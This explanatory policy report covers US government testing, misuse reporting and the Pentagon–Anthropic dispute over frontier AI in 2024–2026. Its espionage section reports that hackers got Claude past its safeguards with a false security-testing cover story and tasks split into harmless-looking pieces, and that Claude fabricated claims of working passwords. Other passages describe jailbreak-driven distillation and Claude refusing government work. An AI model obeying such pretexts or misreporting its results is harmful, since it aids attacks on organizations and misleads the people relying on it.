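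CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it had looked level with models only about two months old. Officials who need to know how close a rival is therefore have good reason to want a government tester with private tests.

The eight-month figure, however, is an average that weights the five subjects equally. DeepSeek's model slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on expert science questions but was far behind on hacking, where CAISI estimated the score from a subset of the tasks. An NSA analyst would want the hacking result separately. None of the nine tests measured how much the model could help someone make a weapon. Because anyone could download the model, the report is better evidence of CAISI's testing skill than of what US developers tell it.

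### The nuclear query classifier

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was separate from CAISI's agreements. Here the government had knowledge of nuclear weapons that the developer needed. An Anthropic engineer can see that a question concerns plutonium, but may not know whether the answer would help someone past a difficult step in building a bomb.

NNSA specialists began testing a version of Anthropic's model Claude in a top secret environment in April 2024. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish work on nuclear weapons from ordinary questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They kept the list's classification low enough for Anthropic's staff to use it, so the company could learn what to look for without receiving weapons data. Anthropic then wrote hundreds of artificial queries, some harmless and some worrying, and used them to develop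 a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in a preliminary test and flagged no harmless ones. The company was already using it on real conversations with Claude, where it did raise some false alarms, for instance when events in the Middle East led people to discuss news about nuclear weapons.

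False alarms matter because real cases are rare. If one conversation in a million came from someone trying to build a weapon, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. A test with a few hundred queries cannot rule out an error rate that low, so somebody still has to review what the classifier flags.

The project gave Anthropic a way to recognize a threat that it could not have identified reliably by itself. In its account, Anthropic focused on detection and did not say whether the NNSA would learn about the people behind flagged conversations. A similar list for biological weapons or hacking would be harder to write, because much of the dangerous knowledge in those fields is already public and has legitimate uses.

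### Money, staff and authority

CAISI depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. A developer without an agreement has no obligation to it, and even a developer with one may provide a model so late that testers have only a few days. Transformer pointed out that neither the companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to CAISI. But cooperation has given CAISI models without safeguards and permission to attack them, which the compulsory reports under Biden's order did not provide. Companies also see some benefit in cooperating. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI offered national security expertise beyond the company's own testing.

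Resources are a more immediate problem. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that CAISI lacked the "manpower, technical staff and also access to compute" of big technology companies, as Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Ji thought the May agreements could help by providing more resources, and Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, said they would help it "scale" its work. The agreements may ease the shortage of computing power if companies run the models for CAISI, but the same staff will also have three more companies' models to test.

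Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years, bringing the total for 2026 to about $15 million. Transformer calculated in July that the UK institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

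The UK institute's results also suggest that funding makes a difference. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies choose what to publish and CAISI may report its most sensitive findings only in private.

In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that CAISI would benefit from more resources and that testers could easily earn more in the private sector. The committee had already approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's annual allocation was still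 $10 million.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Fall replaced him but resigned after a few months. As of November 8, the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order, Hindustan Times reported. CAISI continued to test models and coordinate with other agencies, so the halt may not have slowed warnings to the NSA or the Pentagon. But it made CAISI's work harder for Congress and outside researchers to check. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and as of early November CAISI had not resumed publishing them.

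Some public work continued through partners. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the center.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political appointees might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. It could also get test results more directly to someone with the power to act, but it would take away some of the independence that makes those results valuable.

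## Company reports on hostile users and model theft, 2024 to September 2026

CAISI can test what a model is able to do, but evidence of how people use it is in the developer's records. No general federal law requires developers to report the hostile users they find, but since early 2024 the largest companies have published some cases and privately told the government about others.

### How a developer finds a hostile user

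Many investigations begin with an automated alert. Classifiers scan conversations for signs of misuse, and other software looks for odd patterns in how accounts connect, pay and send requests. Investigators then examine the cases that seem serious. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its software and investigators had caught breaking its rules on hacking.

A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates the later steps. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic kept investigating even though the classifier had blocked every exchange.

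The request led to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional blocks. It also used a zero-data-retention service, under which the developer does not keep customers' conversations. But its operators had used Claude accounts outside that service to help build the platform, and had discussed their customers in those accounts.

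Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and "government authorities", which it did not name. The operator regained access within days. A ban may therefore achieve little by itself, and the banned user learns that someone has noticed. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep watching the accounts, but the developer would then be knowingly serving the people it was investigating.

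Developers decide whom to tell partly by who can act. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a network of more than 20 dating apps that passed off AI characters as real people. It gave Apple and Google details of how the apps got through their stores' reviews, and alerted other AI companies whose models the operators were using. Anthropic usually says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", so the company decides when a case is serious enough. Its lawyers also have to consider liability, privacy and antitrust law.

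### What the companies publish

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the models for routine work such as research, translation and fixing code. OpenAI has since published regular reports on propaganda campaigns, scams and hacking.

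Google's threat researchers report on misuse of its Gemini models and on attacks they find elsewhere. In November 2025 they described malware that used an AI model during an attack to write malicious functions on demand. It was the first known case, according to Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

Two companies may see different parts of the same operation. In July 2026, Microsoft described how hackers were using hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. In September, Anthropic reported that a hacker using the same method had also used Claude. Anthropic's evidence was consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic found more than 20 organizations in the group's plans and operations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.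 It could also see what the spies wanted, including the designs and supply chains of military drones. The NSA would normally have to break into foreign networks to learn this.

These reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic chose its September 2026 cases because they were notable or novel. It said it had found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, in 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, but the report described only five biology cases. Companies rarely name victims or publish enough evidence for outsiders to check who was responsible. They also have a commercial interest in how the cases look. Anthropic, for instance, concluded that its safeguards had pushed a bird flu researcher toward its weaker models, which may well be true but also helps it promote its products.

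Developers do not routinely publish how many cases they refer to the FBI, CISA or the NSA, or what happens to those cases. In February 2025, Microsoft did say it was preparing criminal referrals to US and foreign law enforcement about a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services and resell the access.

Developers can voluntarily share what they know about threats in several ways. CISA's playbook for AI incidents (2025) explains how the agency protects shared information and what it does after receiving a report. Developers can also brief officials on a new threat, and these exchanges may be informal and ongoing, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026). A briefing can happen quickly, but it depends on knowing the right official and may leave no record that another agency could find. CISA's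 position has also become less certain. The White House left it off the AI task force formed in October 2026, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). A clearinghouse that the White House launched in July, described in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), handles software flaws rather than hostile users.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

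In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organizations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

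The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. They also built software that divided each attack into small tasks that each looked like ordinary technical work. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, exploited some of them and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

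Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

The cover story worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Officials therefore knew about the campaign by around the end of September, roughly seven weeks before Anthropic made it public on November 13. The company did not say exactly when it told them or name the agencies.

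There was evidence that the hackers had handed their access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the Claude accounts could not remove those teams from the victims' networks, so the private warnings probably mattered more.

Security researchers soon criticized the public report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as malicious web addresses, that other organizations can look for on their own networks. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that the hackers could have got so much reliable work out of a model that often frustrated other users. Anthropic based its 80% to 90% estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but it did not publish the underlying records or any evidence for blaming the Chinese state. Victims and government agencies may have received some of the missing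 details privately. By September 2026, Anthropic was publishing technical traces for some of its cases.

The House Homeland Security Committee wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on November 26, 2025, asking him to testify. Logan Graham, who led the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, appeared at a joint hearing of two subcommittees on December 17. The cybersecurity subcommittee held another hearing on AI-assisted hacking on June 4, 2026, where Meserole testified. Neither hearing led to a federal requirement to report such campaigns.

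### From company accusations to an official warning about distillation

Developers waited much longer for a detailed official warning about distillation. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether the Chinese company had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported an increase in attempts to extract its models' abilities.

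The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security recounted. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. A developer therefore has to find what connects the accounts, such as a shared network of proxies (intermediary computers that hide where a request comes from).

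On April 23, 2026, the White House made the same accusation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, wrote in a memo that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The State Department sent its diplomats a cable telling them to raise the matter with other governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February.

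The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on September 8, more than six months after Anthropic's accusation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described what each had tried to copy, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The companies had spread their requests across accounts, cloud providers and resellers. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

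According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies argued that distillation lets Chinese developers catch up without the usual research costs, and that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Press accounts of the advisory do not identify the agencies' sources, but developers' logs almost certainly contributed. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 US models, a list that would be hard to compile without the developers' help. Those logs are very unlikely to show what officials in Beijing knew, so the agencies' judgment that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" probably rested on other intelligence. That judgment is weaker than an accusation that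 the Chinese government directed the campaigns.

Anthropic published its own list two days later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's totals, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | In the official advisory? |
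|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Yes |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | No |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | | Yes |
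| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | | No |

StepFun appears only in the advisory, so the evidence against it may have come from another developer or from the agencies themselves. The agencies have not explained why they left out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

Anthropic also came across information with obvious intelligence value. It found that Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's answers. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be connected with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about one person. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. DeepSeek had also forwarded requests, including one that exposed working login details for a Russian government database. The customers almost certainly did not know that an American company had this material. Anthropic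 did not disclose whether US agencies received any of it.

### Whether distillation is wrongful

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the September accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the dispute extends older US complaints about stolen intellectual property and is likely to lead to export controls and sanctions aimed more directly at models and algorithms.

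Distillation is a standard technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models, and some let customers use it to build products that do not compete with theirs. CyberScoop pointed out that US developers are in an awkward position because authors, artists and media companies are suing them for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission. The developers' claim to copyright in their models' answers is weak, since US law protects works by human authors. Their simplest legal complaint is that the Chinese companies broke the developers' terms of use.

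The complaint about methods is stronger, because the methods Anthropic described would be fraud whatever the companies wanted the answers for. It described networks that opened accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, or used stolen API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer's software).

The safety argument against distillation is that a distilled model can acquire a stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic reported from its own research that these can include dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Meserole added that if the developer releases the distilled model openly, anyone can misuse it. This argument does not depend on who owns the answers, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it.

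It is much less clear how far Chinese progress depends on distillation. As of April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published evidence on this, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. In September, the US agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They also argued that DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the data it had taken. But a count of exchanges measures how hard a company tried to copy a model, not how much its own model improved.

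The agencies' advice to developers included better detection, more intelligence sharing, and subtle changes to the answers given to suspected distillers, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The Next Web objected to the last of these because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

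### How companies pool what they know

Strong defenses at one developer may only send attackers to a competitor. Anthropic reported that its Fable model's safeguards were too strong for Zhipu, which gave up trying to copy the model's hacking abilities. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model. Neither developer could have seen the whole campaign from its own records.

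Companies compare such evidence mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2026. SpaceX's AI business, which makes the Grok models, was not a member, although the September advisory listed Grok among the targets of distillation.

All the members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

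- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and training data that someone has tampered with.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to get into models or manipulate them, including details about who might be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety procedures, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share evidence of distillation. People familiar with the arrangement told Bloomberg, in the story Hindustan Times carried, that uncertainty about antitrust rules limited what the companies would share.

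The agreement is between companies, and the government does not automatically receive what they share. One of the future aims in the Forum's February update is secure channels that would include governments. A member can still take its own evidence to an agency, but if three companies together discover that one group is attacking them all, the NSA will learn of it only if someone decides to report it.

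Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster. He also asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to publish information that companies had shared voluntarily. He is probably right about speed, but he also told the subcommittee that the hacking abilities of the 2026 models followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone. If policymakers were surprised anyway, they had not been getting enough information through the existing channels.

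The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. ISACs let organizations in one industry pool warnings about attacks, and banks and electricity companies have long had them. An AI-ISAC could give the government a regular place in exchanges that the Forum's agreement leaves to the companies.

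On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the center's progress an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he did not know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center does not appear to have opened since. A separate organization with the same name held a launch event in October 2025, announced in AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), but it does not appear to be the body the White House planned. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI were still urging AI companies to "establish" intelligence sharing with one another.

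## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the Mythos briefings, early 2026

A company that warns the government about threats may also sell to it, and a dispute over the sale can affect the warnings. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. The company had already briefed senior officials about the model.

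### Two limits on military use

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the relationship and sets out facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

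Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the company could not see the scores or the prompts. It therefore could not detect a forbidden use by the Pentagon, though it could detect a Chinese hacker among its commercial customers.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary for research and engineering. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, made compromise harder on January 9 by ordering that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

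Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

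The formal determination is dated March 3. Michael emailed Amodei the next morning about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's case does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain tasks, so a limit in the contract may become a limit in the software. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion in September, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He pointed out that Claude had already refused tasks for government users, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's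 leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which an officer facing an incoming missile would hardly have time to do.

Testing only partly removes this worry, because developers replace their models every few months. At a hearing on May 19, Katsas said that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon also did not want suppliers adding their own limits to those that Congress and the courts already place on the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stressed the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

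Anthropic's best argument was that it knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The restrictions were partly a developer's warning about its own product, but the Pentagon treated them as an attempt to gain a veto.

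Anthropic also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A customer who dislikes a company's terms can normally leave without declaring the company a security threat. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version first. Michael's memorandum of March 2 had warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a battle. The government's lawyers later abandoned that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. The main example of Claude refusing government work came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version.

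The Pentagon had good reasons to choose another supplier, and the California court agreed that it was free to do so. The Pentagon's reasons for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur were much weaker. Soon after the designation, Lawfare similarly accepted that Claude raised real concerns about reliability but found serious legal problems in what Hegseth and Trump had done.

### Two designations and two rulings

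Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. The Pentagon could therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts while other agencies remained free to use Claude, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The final rulings came in August and September.

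| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, because it trained limits into Claude |
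| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, a chance after the decision was enough |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Upheld the designation, 2-1 |

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority in Washington read "manipulate" to cover any change to how a product works, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably have found no bad motive under the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do. The article notes that under the majority's reading, a software company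 could become a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording does not explain. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Amodei's public advocacy for years and acted only when Anthropic refused its terms. Lin relied on Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memorandum is direct evidence for Lin's view, although Anthropic would probably have lost the contract anyway for refusing the terms. Lin also found that Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating with the company. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence.

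Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

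### What the tests of Mythos found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, after roughly a month of internal testing, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. The tests must have begun at about the time of the designation. Anthropic reported that in these tests Mythos could find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a software maker does not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest it found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

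After finding a flaw, an attacker must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 model produced two in several hundred attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026). In another test, Mythos took control of ten fully patched programs, while earlier models had caused only single, less serious crashes.

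This skill at writing exploits worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Mythos could turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine those into a complete attack. A primitive is a limited power over a program, such as the ability to read memory that should be off limits. One primitive may do little harm, but an attacker with several may be able to take over the machine. Mythos also made such attacks available to people with no security training, who could ask it to look for flaws overnight.

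Anthropic estimated that it had thousands more serious flaws to report to software makers. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), human reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. If those reports were typical, most of the flaws in the backlog were real, but reviewers had checked only a small part of it.

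At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For at least one flaw, Anthropic instead published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. Once the software maker has fixed the flaw, Anthropic can release the file, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash, which would prove what the company knew in April.

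### How the restricted release worked

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that more than 40 companies and organizations, including technology and financial firms, had access. Most used the model to look for exploitable flaws in their own networks. Anthropic chose the partners and monitored their use with classifiers that look for prohibited activity, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the hacking chapter in the company's documentation for the model.

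The plan resembled coordinated vulnerability disclosure, except that defenders received a tool for finding flaws as well as a list of them. A bank with access could search private software that Anthropic had never seen, while organizations without access had to wait for others to find and fix flaws in the products they used.

By June, Anthropic had expanded the project to more companies and to partners in other countries, according to Defense One (2026). Mythos Preview is a different model from its successor, Mythos 5, which the government forced Anthropic to withdraw from June 12 to June 30. Hersman treats the two as one model.

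### Who knew and who had access

The best evidence about the briefings is a declaration that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, submitted in the California case. He stated that Anthropic had briefed senior officials at multiple agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and had later given government partners access to it. The government did not dispute this. Lin's order does not name the officials or give the dates of the first briefings, but it records that Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials on April 17.

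Much of the rest comes from people whom reporters did not name. The table separates the two kinds of evidence.

| Agency | Contact with Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Discussed possible collaboration with Amodei on April 17 | Court record |
| Several agencies, not named | Received briefings before the release to outside partners | Court record |
| Commerce Department | Received a briefing; CAISI was reportedly testing the model by April 21 | Unnamed Anthropic official; press reports |
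| CISA | Received a briefing but had no access on April 21; access was imminent by June | Unnamed Anthropic official; two other unnamed sources; later press reports |
| NSA | Was using the model by April 21 | Press reports, some of which the court cited |
| NASA | Began deploying the model around mid-April | Press reports that the court cited |
| Treasury Department | Was seeking access in April | Press reports |

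Anthropic confirmed that it was in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, according to TechYes' *Anthropic mythos preview cisa left out*. Anthropic did not publicly name the agencies.

The NSA's reported use of Mythos is the most surprising case, since the agency belongs to the Pentagon. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about September 1. That gave them time to phase out existing tools, but it does not explain why the NSA could take on a new one. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Officials evidently decided that they needed Anthropic's most dangerous model even though they had rejected the company as a supplier of military software.

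### Executive briefings as a way to warn the government

Anthropic briefed senior officials on the findings within about a month of starting its tests. Under the quarterly reporting that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, results from March might not have arrived until mid-May. Briefings also let officials ask questions immediately and can reach people with enough authority to set several agencies to work.

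But nothing required Anthropic to brief anyone, and the company decided whom to tell and how much to show them. It knew whom to call after years of classified projects, which a newer developer might not. Officials who are briefed have to rely on the company's account unless an agency such as CAISI or the NSA has the model and can check.

CISA is the clearest example of an agency that heard about a model but could not use it. Two weeks after the announcement, it still could not run Mythos, although more than 40 other organizations could. Axios' sources did not give a reason. The administration had been shrinking CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff, but the reporters could not establish whether that had delayed its access.

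Information also moved slowly inside the government. The White House's budget office began setting up rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the agencies' technology and cybersecurity chiefs were told to expect more information "in the coming weeks", the Miami Herald reported. As late as June, some federal technology leaders, who would have to help fix the government's own systems, were privately complaining that the national cyber director's office had not adequately briefed them on using Mythos to scan for flaws, according to Defense One. Hersman described government and industry's dealings over Mythos as a "pickup game" in which both made up the rules as they went along.

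### Whether the dispute cost the government information

The dispute interrupted some work. On March 2, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and it sent the company stop-work orders. The agency had helped Anthropic build its classifier for questions about nuclear weapons, but the court's order does not specify whether that project stopped. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, planned firewall blocks to keep its staff from using Anthropic's tools, and offices in the Commerce Department removed the company's products.

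These orders concerned using Claude and paying Anthropic. None of the orders described in the court's ruling barred officials from listening to the company. Lin's temporary injunction of March 26 lifted the government-wide ban 12 days before the Mythos announcement. The dates of the first briefings are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether they took place during the ban or after it.

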